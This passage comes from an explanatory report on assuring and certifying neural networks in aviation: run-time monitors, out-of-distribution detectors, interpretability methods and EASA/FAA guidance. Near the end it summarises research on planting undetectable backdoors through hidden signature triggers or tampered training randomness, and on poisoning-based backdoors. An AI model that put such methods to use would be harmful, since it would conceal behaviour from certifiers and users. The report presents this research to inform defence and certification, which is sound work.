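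Slowing down gives the network and the monitors more time to improve their estimates, and it shortens the stopping distance. In the earlier example, halving the aircraft's speed would halve its sideways speed and its braking time. The aircraft would then drift only 0.75 metres while stopping, so the monitor could wait until the aircraft was 8.25 metres from the centreline before braking.

The engineers trained the network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon to provoke unsafe behaviour. They first ran it without run-time assurance, and when they added the assurance, the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. They also trained a network only on afternoon images and ran it at noon, and the system slowed or halted the aircraft based on its predicted distance from the centreline. *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems* concludes that the architecture could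 maintain safety despite defects in the network. Cofer's presentation shows individual runs, not how often the monitors missed errors or stopped the aircraft needlessly, so it is good evidence that the mechanism can work but little evidence of how reliable it is.

A fourth monitor estimated whether the camera images resembled the training data, but the system used it only to decide when the aircraft could recover from a slow or halt command. The other three did not need to recognise afternoon light, and they could have responded the same way if snow or a mislabelled batch of images had caused the error.

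### Two plans for one encounter

The second demonstration took place in the air. Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction*, describe Boeing's collision-avoidance network, which has two hidden layers of 256 neurons. It takes eight inputs, including the speed and heading of both aircraft, and proposes a route around the other aircraft. The route has 20 waypoints, 20 seconds apart, and takes less than 60 milliseconds to calculate.

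In more than 10,000 random simulated encounters, the network avoided the other aircraft and returned to its original route 98 per cent of the time. Osipychev and colleagues considered the 2 per cent failure rate too high for the network to work alone and called for a safety layer. In most of the failures, the other aircraft started so close that the conflict was probably inevitable and a fallback could not have helped. A designer would have to exclude such encounters from the situations the system is meant to handle, for example by requiring earlier warning.

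Boeing demonstrated the planner in 2021 on a Cessna Caravan, a single-engine turboprop, at an airport in Washington State. In the flights that Cofer describes, Collins Aerospace supplied the run-time assurance, and a second aircraft acted as the intruder and broadcast its position by radio. After an alert, the network and a conventional backup planner each proposed a route. The run-time assurance system predicted the intruder's path and the aircraft's own path under each plan, assessed whether the two aircraft would stay far enough apart, and selected a plan for the autopilot.

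The team flew ordinary encounters from several directions, an encounter with a moving weather cell, and one in which they deliberately used a defective network. Cofer says run-time assurance guaranteed that there was no unintended behaviour in these flights. As with the taxiing test, Cofer's presentations do not give a measured success rate for the protected system, and one defective network cannot represent every way a network might fail. But the monitor did not need a list of possible defects, because it checked the proposed route. In principle, the same check could catch the failure to turn away from an oncoming aircraft that formal analysis found in Boeing's network.

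The guarantee depends on the predicted paths. Boeing trained the network on intruders that kept to their planned course, but a real pilot may turn. An intruder flying at 70 metres per second that turns by 10 degrees will be about 1.2 kilometres from its predicted path 100 seconds later. The system therefore has to repeat its assessment during the encounter. In one of Cofer's test cases, a new plan extended the period the assessment covered.

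### Measuring unfamiliarity

Predicting separation is practical because other equipment on the aircraft measures position and speed. Without an independent measurement to compare with the network's output, engineers may instead use out-of-distribution detection, which tries to identify inputs that differ from the training data. Most methods give each input a score and raise an alarm when the score crosses a threshold.

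The simplest score is the network's confidence in its preferred class:

s(x) = largest value of p(c | x) over the classes c

If the system raises an alarm whenever the network's confidence is below 90 per cent, an image classified with 60 per cent confidence triggers it. This method needs almost no extra computation, but it fails when the network is confidently wrong, which happens often on adversarial examples and can happen on inputs far from the training data.

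Another common method uses the numbers in the layer just before the output, known as features. During training, the developer records the average features μ_c of each class and a table Σ of how the features vary together. The Mahalanobis score of a new input with features e(x) is

s(x) = −min over c of (e(x) − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ.

The Mahalanobis score is the negative of the squared distance from an input to the nearest class average, scaled by the normal variation in each direction. Suppose a class has two independent features that average 0 and have variances of 9 and 1. The points (3, 0) and (0, 3) have the same Euclidean distance from the average, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 3²/9 = 1 and 3²/1 = 9. The second point is much more unusual because the second feature rarely varies that much.

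A third method trains another network, an autoencoder, to compress each image and then reconstruct it. Training on familiar images should make the reconstruction error small for familiar images and larger for others. Koutsoukos, in *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, converts this error into a p-value, the share of familiar calibration images with an error at least as large. The autoencoder produces N slightly different reconstructions of each image, and the method combines their p-values into one number:

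M = ∫₀¹ ∏ ε · p_k^(ε − 1) dε, where the product runs over k = 1, …, N.

Five p-values of 0.5 give M ≈ 0.3, while five of 0.01 give M ≈ 8,000. The detector then accumulates M over successive images so that the alarm responds to a persistent change.

Researchers often measure a detector by its AUROC, which is the chance that it rates a random unfamiliar input as stranger than a random familiar one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Koutsoukos tested a related detector on Boeing's airport images. The detector was trained on 23,403 images of aeroplanes and ground vehicles, and images of people were the unfamiliar class. Its AUROC was about 0.85, so it rated a familiar image as stranger than an image of a person in roughly 15 per cent of comparisons between the two.

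### Are the detectors measuring the right thing?

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) argues that better detection scores cannot fix the main problem. Training a network to tell cars from trucks does not require it to learn what distinguishes either from a dog. Low confidence means that the network does not clearly favour "car" or "truck", and features far from those of the training images mean that its internal description of the image is unusual. Neither measures whether the image came from outside the training distribution.

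They tested 14 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. With the threshold set to accept 95 per cent of familiar images, methods based on the classifier's output scores accepted more than 60 per cent of unfamiliar ones on average. These methods also performed poorly on familiar photographs that contained several objects. The classifier's scores did not clearly favour one object, and the AUROC for separating these photographs from unfamiliar ones was only about 0.6.

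Detectors that use a network's features can fail as well. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its features for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis score achieved an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. To find out how well any feature-based method could do, they trained a simple classifier on features from both familiar and unfamiliar images, although a real detector would not have the unfamiliar ones. Even with features from a very large model trained on internet-scale data, this classifier's AUROC on a difficult benchmark was below 0.95. Practical detectors did worse because they also counted differences in irrelevant features, and which features were relevant depended on the unfamiliar images.

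The proposed remedies have problems of their own:

- Training a network to be unsure about a set of unusual images improved detection on most benchmarks, but reduced accuracy by more than 10 per cent on familiar kinds of object in altered images.
- Adding an "anything else" class helped only when the examples in it resembled the unfamiliar inputs that came later. With cups and skyscrapers as the examples, a network recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters.
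- A model that estimates how probable each input is can become worse at detection as it fits the familiar data better.

Detection also has theoretical limits. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) proves that in some settings no method can come close to the best possible detector, however many familiar examples it is given. Overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs can cause this. If a hazy image could come from either source, the best decision depends on how common each source is in service, which can't be learned from familiar examples alone. The paper also finds that some assumptions behind the impossibility results may not hold in practice, and gives conditions under which detection can be learned.

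Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, turn several of the negative results into positive ones by relaxing the definition of learnability. Their definition lets the number of examples needed vary from case to case, whereas the original requires one number to be enough for every case. A developer who does not know which case applies may therefore still be unable to tell when the dataset is large enough.

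For safety, an engineer may not need to know whether an input is novel. Li and colleagues point out that users often want a network to handle a noisy image, or one from a different hospital, rather than reject it. A confidence score that fails to detect novelty may still help predict errors, as activation patterns did for handwritten digits. But it cannot be the only protection, because networks make some of their most dangerous errors with high confidence.

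### Failures without unusual readings

All these methods look for inputs that differ from normal data. *Detection of unknown unknowns in autonomous systems*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, concerns failures in which the underlying system's behaviour changes but the distribution of the data does not. Suppose an aircraft's steering becomes less responsive. Its speed, heading and steering commands may stay within their usual ranges, even though each command now turns the aircraft less than it should.

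The paper introduces eight benchmarks for such failures. Their training data contain conventional anomalies but none of the new kind. Existing detectors performed much worse on these benchmarks once the researchers removed two common aids. The first was using the test data to help choose the alarm threshold. The second, point adjustment, uses the correct answers to count missed readings as detected. In its usual form, one alarm anywhere in a fault earns credit for the whole fault. If a fault lasts 1,000 readings, a program that raises alarms at random on 1 per cent of readings has a 99.996 per cent chance of full credit. With both aids, even untrained methods could match or beat established detectors.

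The paper's own method recovers a model of how the system behaves and checks whether new data fit it. Without either aid, it outperformed the other detectors on all eight benchmarks and on six existing datasets. The input manager in F3269 similarly uses a known model to compare independent measurements. Both methods check how readings relate to each other, so they can detect the weakened steering even when every reading looks normal.

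### The cost of an alarm

If unfamiliar inputs are rare, most alarms will be false. Suppose one image in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 40 per cent of unfamiliar images while wrongly rejecting 5 per cent of familiar ones. Among a million images, it would catch 40 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and raise about 50,000 false alarms. With a camera that takes ten images a second, the detector would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average.

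Requiring three alarms in a row would reduce the false-alarm rate to about one in 8,000 if the errors were independent. But consecutive images share the same light and scenery, so the real reduction could be much smaller. Waiting for three alarms also delays the response, as the one-second pause before braking did in the fatal Uber crash.

False alarms can be dangerous. An aircraft that stops on a runway because of one may be in the path of another that is landing, and every unnecessary switch to the fallback relies on a system that could fail. ASTM therefore tells designers to set an acceptable false-alarm rate and to prevent rapid switching back and forth between the network and the fallback.

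A safe fallback may also be hard to find. A taxiing aircraft can usually stop. In the German Aerospace Center's design for a low-flying cargo drone, the flight ends if the drone leaves its permitted area. Nagarajan and colleagues describe this as a way to keep the drone from flying over people. An airliner in flight with passengers aboard has neither option. If its camera network fails during an approach in fog, the fallback must either find the runway by other means or climb away safely, and it must meet the assurance level that the network could not. ASTM lets a person serve as the fallback, but that person has to be ready, and Uber's safety driver was not.

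Cofer lists a potential problem with this approach, which is that engineers may be unable to build monitors and fallbacks that are easier to verify than the network. The autoencoder, for example, also gets its behaviour from training data, and Koutsoukos's material describes its computation as comparable in complexity to that of the network it monitors. Such a monitor may still catch errors, but certifying it raises the same questions as certifying the network.

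### Monitoring the physical state

Monitoring the aircraft's physical state avoids much of this difficulty because it does not depend on detecting novel inputs. The monitor can detect that an aircraft is 7 metres from the centreline whether the cause is afternoon light, a mislabelled image or a deliberate backdoor. It needs a reliable measurement of distance and a limit, and engineers can trace both to a requirement.

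US Air Force F-16s carry a ground-collision avoidance system that follows this principle. ASTM uses ground-collision avoidance as a worked example of run-time assurance, with the pilot as the untrusted component. The system monitors the aircraft's motion relative to the terrain, and when impact is imminent it passes control to an autopilot, which flies a recovery manoeuvre. The system does not have to determine whether the pilot is disoriented or unconscious, and no one has to certify how the pilot will behave.

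This protection covers only hazards that designers have defined and that trusted sensors can measure in time. The taxiing monitors measured the aircraft's distance from the centreline, so if the camera network had missed a vehicle parked on the line, they would not have revealed the mistake before a collision. Detecting the vehicle would require another sensor, such as radar, and a trustworthy way to interpret its readings.

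## Can interpretability supply the missing structure?

Cofer finds nothing in a trained network that traces to a requirement because nobody designs the network's parts. But it may still have parts, and mechanistic interpretability research tries to find them and work out what each one does. If this research succeeded, a reviewer could compare a network's mechanisms with its requirements and question any mechanism that no requirement explains, as the reviewer of the horn program did with lines 4 and 5.

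### Features and circuits

A feature is a direction in a layer's activation space that stands for something, such as haze. A circuit is a set of connected features or neurons that carries out a step of the computation.

Researchers look for directions because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Suppose two neurons in a runway network output h + s and h − s, where h is the amount of haze in the image and s is the amount of snow. Each neuron's output depends on both, but the two outputs together are enough to separate them. If the outputs are 4 and 2, half their sum gives h = 3 and half their difference gives s = 1. Real networks are harder to untangle, partly because they seem to represent many more features than they have neurons.

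To check an explanation, researchers replace the activity of some part of the network with zero, or with its average, and measure how the output changes. They call this ablation.

### A network that finds the largest number

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues analysed a longer version of the task given to networks A and B. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92 per cent of the about 16.8 million possible sequences.

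Each network has one attention layer, which gives every number in the sequence a weight and combines information about the numbers in proportion to those weights. Gross and colleagues found that the networks solve the task in two steps:

1. The weight grows exponentially with the number. Adding 1 to a number multiplies its weight by about 3.4.
2. The network copies the numbers into its output scores in proportion to their weights.

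For the sequence 50, 47, 20, 3, the 50 gets about 98 per cent of the weight, so the network easily selects it. For 50, 49, 49, 49, it gets only 53 per cent, so a tester who knows the mechanism would try sequences like this one. The analysis also showed that the copying step is reliable only for numbers above about 7. About one sequence in 7,000 consists entirely of numbers below 7, so random tests would seldom reveal the weakness.

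If this explanation is right, the order of the numbers should hardly matter. Gross and colleagues therefore removed the part of the attention calculation that depends on position. Average accuracy afterwards was 99.93 per cent, almost the same as before.

### Shorter proofs with weaker guarantees

A developer can prove how accurate such a network is by running it on every sequence, but this takes far too long for larger tasks. Gross and colleagues used the mechanism to write shorter proofs. In one, they examine only sequences with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other) and use the results to bound the network's accuracy on all other sequences.

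| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with up to three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Use more of the mechanism | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The three-number proof takes about four million times less computation than running every sequence. Its guarantee is weaker because the proof must assume that every unexplained part does as much harm as possible. If ten unexplained parts can each shift a score by 0.1 in either direction, the shifts will usually partly cancel, leaving a total of about 0.3, but a proof must allow for 1.0. Gross and colleagues call the build-up of such errors a key challenge for the method.

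The weaker guarantee matters a great deal when the claim is that errors are absent. A proof of 95.31 per cent accuracy does not rule out errors on about 787,000 sequences, whereas the networks actually fail on about 13,000. Somebody also has to write each proof by hand, which *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies as the main obstacle to applying the method to larger models.

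### Explanations that seemed complete

Researchers can believe they have explained a network fully when part of it is still a closed box. The best-known example is a small transformer that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found that the network treats addition as rotation around a circle, and confirmed this by ablation. As *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) sets out the steps, the network turns each number into angles at five frequencies, adds the angles, and gives each possible answer c the score

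sum of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) over k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

Every term equals 1 when c is right. A single frequency would not be enough, because at k = 14 an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998. At k = 35 that answer scores −0.99, so the sum separates it clearly from the right answer.

This account describes the inputs and outputs of the network's middle layer, but not how the layer computes the outputs from the inputs. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains this computation for a related network. Each neuron computes the area of one thin rectangle, and the areas add up to an approximation of an integral that gives the required cosine. The paper confirms this explanation by using it to bound the layer's error without running every input.

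Attempts to write proofs have exposed other gaps. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) concludes that earlier explanations of networks for a more general kind of arithmetic do not fully account for their behaviour. An explanation of one network may also not apply after retraining. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that researchers have found different mechanisms for the same addition task under different training settings, and that two mechanisms can coexist in one network. The mechanism for finding the largest number held in all 151 networks, but Gross and colleagues had to check each one.

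### Neuron patterns that imply an answer

Property inference means looking for a pattern of neurons being on or off that guarantees something about the output. It doesn't require a full explanation of the network. In network B, for example, whenever the first neuron is off, the output is x₂, which is then the larger number. Cofer lists the technique among tools for trustworthy machine learning.

Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, studied one of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. They recorded which neurons were on for 384,221 inputs and used decision-tree learning to find patterns that always accompanied a particular advisory. One pattern in the fifth layer accompanied "clear of conflict" on 109,417 inputs. After they tightened this pattern, a verifier proved that it always led to that advisory.

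Such a pattern can divide a difficult proof into two easier ones. Gopinath and colleagues wanted to show that a certain kind of distant encounter always produces "clear of conflict". They proved that every such encounter produces the pattern and that the pattern produces the advisory, which took 7 minutes instead of 31. Faster verifiers have since made that saving less important, but the patterns also gave engineers statements about the network to review. One was that the speeds of the two aircraft do not affect the advice in a particular encounter. Experts on the system confirmed that this was correct and new to them.

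But the patterns come from recorded inputs, so they may leave out the behaviour that matters. The training inputs for network A suggest that the output is x₁ when the second neuron is off and x₂ when the first is off. Both statements are true and agree with the requirement. The faulty case, with both neurons on, never occurs in the data, and a larger network has far too many patterns for anyone to list the missing ones. For a different ACAS Xu property, the best pattern covered only 5,276 of the 7,618 relevant recorded inputs.

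### Networks trained to be readable

Developers can also try to train networks that are easier to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models to write Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had few connections, and the circuits for simple tasks were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

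One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, determines whether the model ends quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects an opening mark, another records which kind it is, and an attention step copies that record to the end of the text. When Gao and colleagues froze everything outside one of their circuits at its average activity, the model could still do the task, but its performance fell severely when they froze only the circuit.

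Another circuit revealed unintended behaviour. In Python, a list inside another list needs two closing brackets. The circuit estimates how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Two brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give only 0.02. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that the model would close long nested lists with too few brackets, and that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment would make it add one too many. The long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers found the fault by reading the mechanism and then worked out which inputs would trigger it. They could not have done this by measuring neuron coverage.

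Sparse models are easier to read, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to match the efficiency of ordinary ones. Each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand took about a day of a researcher's work. *Sparse Transformer* (2026), which uses a different sparse design, reports that a wider network can make up for some of the lost performance. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that it is still difficult to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

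Most of a sparse model remains unexplained. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set individual weights to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when each weight mattered, and they tested the rule on new text. In one of OpenAI's sparse models, the rules held up reliably for 15 per cent of the non-zero weights sampled, compared with 0.4 per cent in Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model. Even a successful rule doesn't explain what the weight does.

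### Explanations tested on familiar inputs

Researchers usually judge a circuit by whether it gives the same output as the whole network on a sample of inputs. Such agreement can prove little. Networks A and B, for example, agree on all three training inputs but compute different functions. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) makes the same point about circuits in language models. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits of equal size and found that the circuit with the better standard score sometimes does worse on new data.

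Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured how far a circuit's agreement with the full network extends beyond the sampled images. They looked for circuits in four image networks, including one trained on TaxiNet, a set of images for steering a taxiing aircraft. They used a verifier to check whether each circuit stayed close to the full network under every small change to the images. For TaxiNet, only 9.5 per cent of the circuits chosen by sampling passed. When they used the verifier to choose the circuits, all of them passed and were only slightly larger, but each took about 180 seconds to find instead of a hundredth of a second. The guarantee still covers only images close to the chosen ones.

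Researchers often read a large language model's features from a second network, trained to imitate part of the model with fewer active neurons. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) gives an example in which the features indicate that a request concerns growing a pathogen. Replacing a word with a synonym makes the features indicate workplace culture instead. Across five families of models, replacing one word left roughly 11 to 18 of the 20 strongest features unchanged, averaged over the layers. Rewriting the whole sentence left as few as 5 unchanged.

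The imitation is only part of the problem, because GPT-2 itself changed its next-word prediction after 21 per cent of the one-word replacements. Ladner and Althoff also used special training to reduce the largest provable difference between one layer of GPT-2 and its imitation by about 90 per cent. Even then, they could prove survival under such replacements for only two or three of the top 20 features.

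### What the unexplained part may contain

Suppose network B had a third neuron, so that its output was

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) + 100 · ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.9).

The new neuron is off for all three training inputs and for 99.5 per cent of the permitted inputs, but it is on at (1, 1), where the network outputs 11. Ablating it on the training data does not change the network's outputs, so a researcher who tested only on that data could reasonably report that the other two neurons completely explain the network's behaviour.

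In a network this small, the developer would notice the extra neuron and delete it. In a large one, deleting everything unexplained could also remove the network's ability to handle snow or another rare condition. To avoid that, the developer would first have to explain all the intended behaviour, and nobody has done that for a network of practical size.

A dishonest developer could make the unwanted part practically impossible to find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a company to train a loan-approval network. The company adds a check for a digital signature hidden in the last digits of an application, and the network changes its answer whenever the signature is valid. Only somebody with the secret key can produce a valid signature, so a tester without the key has almost no chance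 of finding an input that reveals the change. The method works for any network, but it guarantees secrecy only against people who test the network without reading its weights.

Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a stronger result for two simple types of network, one of which has a single layer of ReLU neurons with random weights. The dishonest trainer uses the agreed data and program, and tampers only with the program's random numbers. No efficient algorithm can then distinguish the network from an honestly trained one, even with access to all the weights and the training data. "Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. The proof assumes certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

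Accidental faults are different because nobody has chosen them to be hard to find. The stronger result also does not cover deep networks trained in the usual way. But for the networks it does cover, no efficient inspection can accept honestly trained networks and also guarantee that every network it accepts is free of hidden behaviour, because it would accept the tampered ones too. A certification authority would therefore also need evidence about the training. One remedy that Goldwasser and colleagues discuss is for the customer to supply the random numbers used in training and check that the trainer used them.

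Unwanted behaviour learned only from labels cannot be hidden this well. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, points out that poisoning teaches the network to recognise a trigger from labelled examples. A defender with as many labelled examples could repeat the training and learn to recognise the trigger too. The same reasoning suggests that a fault learned from mislabelled data, such as the horn network's silence around 137 feet, has no cryptographic protection. But the defender needs examples of inputs that cause the behaviour, and has none if the fault is undiscovered.

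### Evidence for an aircraft

Some researchers want to use interpretability as part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, tried this with a network that locates points on a runway in camera images. They accept that such a network cannot be fully explained, so they propose a minimum condition that it must rely mainly on the runway's structure rather than on the style of the image.

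Researchers broke a network's activations down into 512 features, using images from four sources, including a flight simulator and satellite photographs. They classed a feature as content if it was active about equally often in all four sources, and as style otherwise. About 82 per cent of the network's reliance was on content features. A reviewer can look at the image patches that activate each feature, and the patches for content features showed things like runway edges and threshold markings.

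This is more than accuracy figures provide, but it is weak evidence that nothing unwanted remains. A version of the network trained from scratch had an average error of 7.4 pixels on test images, compared with 4.4 for the other version, yet its score of 80 per cent was statistically indistinguishable from the other's. The method would also class as content any shortcut that appeared equally often in all four sources.

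Valentin and colleagues also built a monitor that checks whether enough of the expected features are active. Using 34 of the 512 features, it distinguished images with a runway from images without one, with an AUROC of 0.96. They made the images without a runway by cropping the runway out, so the result does not show how the monitor would perform when haze hides the runway.

Researchers are divided about how much further such evidence can go, and some express both hope and doubt. Valentin and colleagues call interpretability a practical building block for future aviation safety cases. Hadad and colleagues expect provable explanations to reach larger networks as verifiers improve. Gao and colleagues suggest building a sparse counterpart to an ordinary model for one important kind of behaviour, such as deception, and think this could be valuable in a safety case. They have tried linking sparse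 and ordinary models only on simple coding tasks, and they acknowledge that more capable models may work in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

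## What do regulators accept today?

No method described so far can show on its own that a large network has no unintended behaviour. Aviation regulators therefore ask for several kinds of evidence together and are starting with functions whose failure would do limited harm. EASA began by writing general guidance for developers, while the FAA began with individual projects and expects broader standards to follow from them.

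### Learning assurance

EASA's approach, called learning assurance, adapts development assurance to programs that learn from data. Developers must carry out planned and systematic work that gives adequate confidence that they have found and corrected the errors in the learning process, and that the finished network generalises and is robust enough. According to an EASA paper quoted by Aviation Today (2021), the main challenge is to guarantee that a network trained on samples will perform adequately on operational data it was not trained on.

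EASA set out the details in a concept paper, whose second issue appeared in March 2024. The paper lists objectives and how EASA expects developers to meet them. It is not a regulation, but EASA can apply it to a particular project through a special condition or a similar document. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA has already done this for applications from several manufacturers. In 2025, they expected the first formal approvals by the end of that year.

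Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. The left side runs down from the requirements for the aircraft to the code, and the right side runs back up through tests of larger and larger parts. EASA turns the V into a W by adding the training and testing of the network before anyone builds the aircraft software. For a network that finds runways, the process would go like this:

1. The team states what the network must do, which conditions its ODD includes, and how good the data must be. Experts review these requirements for completeness.
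2. The team collects, labels and cleans the images, then divides them into training, validation and test sets. The test set must share no image with the other two.
3. The team records its choices for training, including the network's design, the loss function, the starting weights and the settings. It also confirms that the network cannot continue learning in service.
4. It trains candidate networks and uses the validation set to choose between them.
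5. It tests the chosen network on the test set. If the network fails and the team changes the data or the settings, it may need a new test set.
6. It converts the network into a form that runs on the aircraft's computer.
7. It repeats the tests on the installed network and checks that the conversion has preserved the network's properties.
8. It goes back over the data and the tests to confirm that they were complete.
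9. It checks the original requirements in the full system by conventional methods.

Step 5 is the middle peak of the W. Several objectives for these steps concern the kinds of failure described in earlier sections.

| EASA objective | What the developer must do | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| LM-04, LM-14 | State how much worse the network could perform in service than in development, and check this on the test set | Poor generalisation |
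| LM-11 | Analyse how the result of training varies with the data, the random starting weights and the settings | Equally accurate networks that behave differently |
| LM-12 | Verify across the whole ODD that disturbances such as sensor noise do not upset the output | Instability |
| LM-13 | Test edge cases, inputs unlike the training data and adversarial inputs | Lack of robustness |
| DM-08 | Confirm that the ODD is right and that the test data cover it | Gaps in the data |
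| LM-16, IMP-12 | Confirm that the tests cover every requirement and every pair of ODD parameters | Incomplete testing |

Some of these are easier to write down than to satisfy. For LM-04, EASA gives the example of a bound from learning theory:

gap < √((d · ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n)

Here the gap is the difference between the error rate in development and in service, n is the number of training examples, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. The VC dimension, d, is the largest number of examples that this type of network could fit however they were labelled. If d is 100,000 and n is a million, the bound allows the error rate to be up to 55 percentage points higher in service than in development. With a billion examples, the limit is about 3 points. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too large for neural networks unless developers have an unreasonable amount of data,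 and its MLEAP project later found them inconclusive for deep networks. Developers can instead calculate a bound from a large test set kept separate from the training data.

LM-13 has a similar difficulty. EASA considers formal methods promising for this objective, but notes that they currently seem limited to the neighbourhood of individual inputs.

### Covering conditions instead of code

Step 8 serves the same purpose as structural coverage in DO-178C. EASA says it supports "confidence in the absence of unintended behaviour", which is almost the same wording as in DO-178C. Analysts using DO-178C check whether the tests have run every line of code, while those following EASA's guidance check whether the tests have covered every operating condition, including every pair of ODD parameters.

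This is a better question to ask about a network, because checking pairs would reveal the gap in network A's training data that neuron coverage missed.

But the check can find gaps only among the listed parameters, whereas a coverage tool reports an unexecuted line of code even if nobody suspected it was there. EASA tries to limit the risk of missing a parameter by having experts review the list at the start and the team reassess the ODD at the end, so the result depends on what those people think of.

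EASA also wants engineers to be able to explain, at least partly, how the network produces its outputs, and treats this as further evidence that the network has no unintended functions. Where a full explanation is impossible, it expects additional safety measures to reduce the remaining risk. The network's requirements must include the run-time checks described earlier, which monitor the ODD and detect unfamiliar inputs.

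Even with all this evidence, EASA will at first accept only systems in which no machine-learned part needs DAL A or B. It also restricts networks trained without labels to DAL D, partly because it is harder to show that they generalise.

### From guidance to rules

EASA has begun to turn the guidance into rules. Its Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025, proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA says these respond to the requirements for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act.

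The proposal covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to them by September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular fields of aviation. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (AIN, 2025) reported that EASA planned to issue it in 2026.

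EASA (2026) also published a draft third issue of the concept paper, Proposed Issue 03, on 3 June 2026 and invited comments until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning. The second issue did not fully cover it, so developers of networks that learned from rewards, like Boeing's collision-avoidance planner, had little guidance. The draft also covers what EASA calls advanced automation, in which the human user may be elsewhere or absent altogether. EASA (2026) presents the draft as a basis for future rules, so it does not yet give developers a settled route to approval.

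### Six characteristics of a finished network

When a project raises new questions, the FAA and the applicant agree on how to show that the product complies with the regulations, and record the agreement in an issue paper. Under the FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI, developers should use existing safety processes except where these are clearly insufficient. The first approvals will be for networks that do not change after they enter service.

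In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics that determine whether a trained network can reliably meet its requirements. Bezzecchi and colleagues say that developers will have to set requirements for these characteristics and give evidence that the deployed system meets them. The squaring network from an earlier section, trained on the whole numbers from 0 to 3, can illustrate all six. Suppose its ODD is the range from 0 to 3 and every input is equally likely.

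| Characteristic | Meaning | Squaring network |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the outputs agree with the answers in the developer's data | Exact for all four examples |
| Behaviour | What the network outputs: "intended" inside the ODD, "unintended" outside it | 2.5 for an input of 1.5 is intended; 24 for an input of 6 is unintended |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of the error in use | 0.17 on average |
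| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the calculated output is | An 80 per cent chance that the error is below 0.24 |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input changes | At most 5 units for each unit of input |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs | Examples at 0, 1, 2 and 3, with nothing in between |

The FAA's definition of unintended behaviour is much narrower than Cofer's. Network A's wrong output at (1, 1) counts as intended under the FAA's definition because that input is inside the permitted range. Boeing's failure to turn away from an oncoming aircraft would also count as intended if the ODD included such encounters.

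The FAA would treat these errors as problems of precision, expected error or data completeness. Much then depends on how the developer words the requirements. Suppose a network that estimates distance is wrong by 1 metre on 99,999 images and by 1,000 metres on one. Its average error is 1.01 metres, which might well meet a requirement for expected error. A pilot would care much more about the single bad estimate, so the developer also needs a requirement that limits the largest error or the frequency of large ones.

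The narrow definition does have a practical advantage. The developer has to show that the network is accurate enough only inside the ODD, and can rely on a monitor to stop the aircraft from using the output when conditions fall outside it.

### The draft joint standard

European and American regulators accept DO-178C for ordinary software, and aircraft makers would like a counterpart for machine learning. A joint committee of EUROCAE and the American standards body SAE International has been working on one since 2019. EUROCAE calls the document ED-324 and SAE calls it ARP6983.

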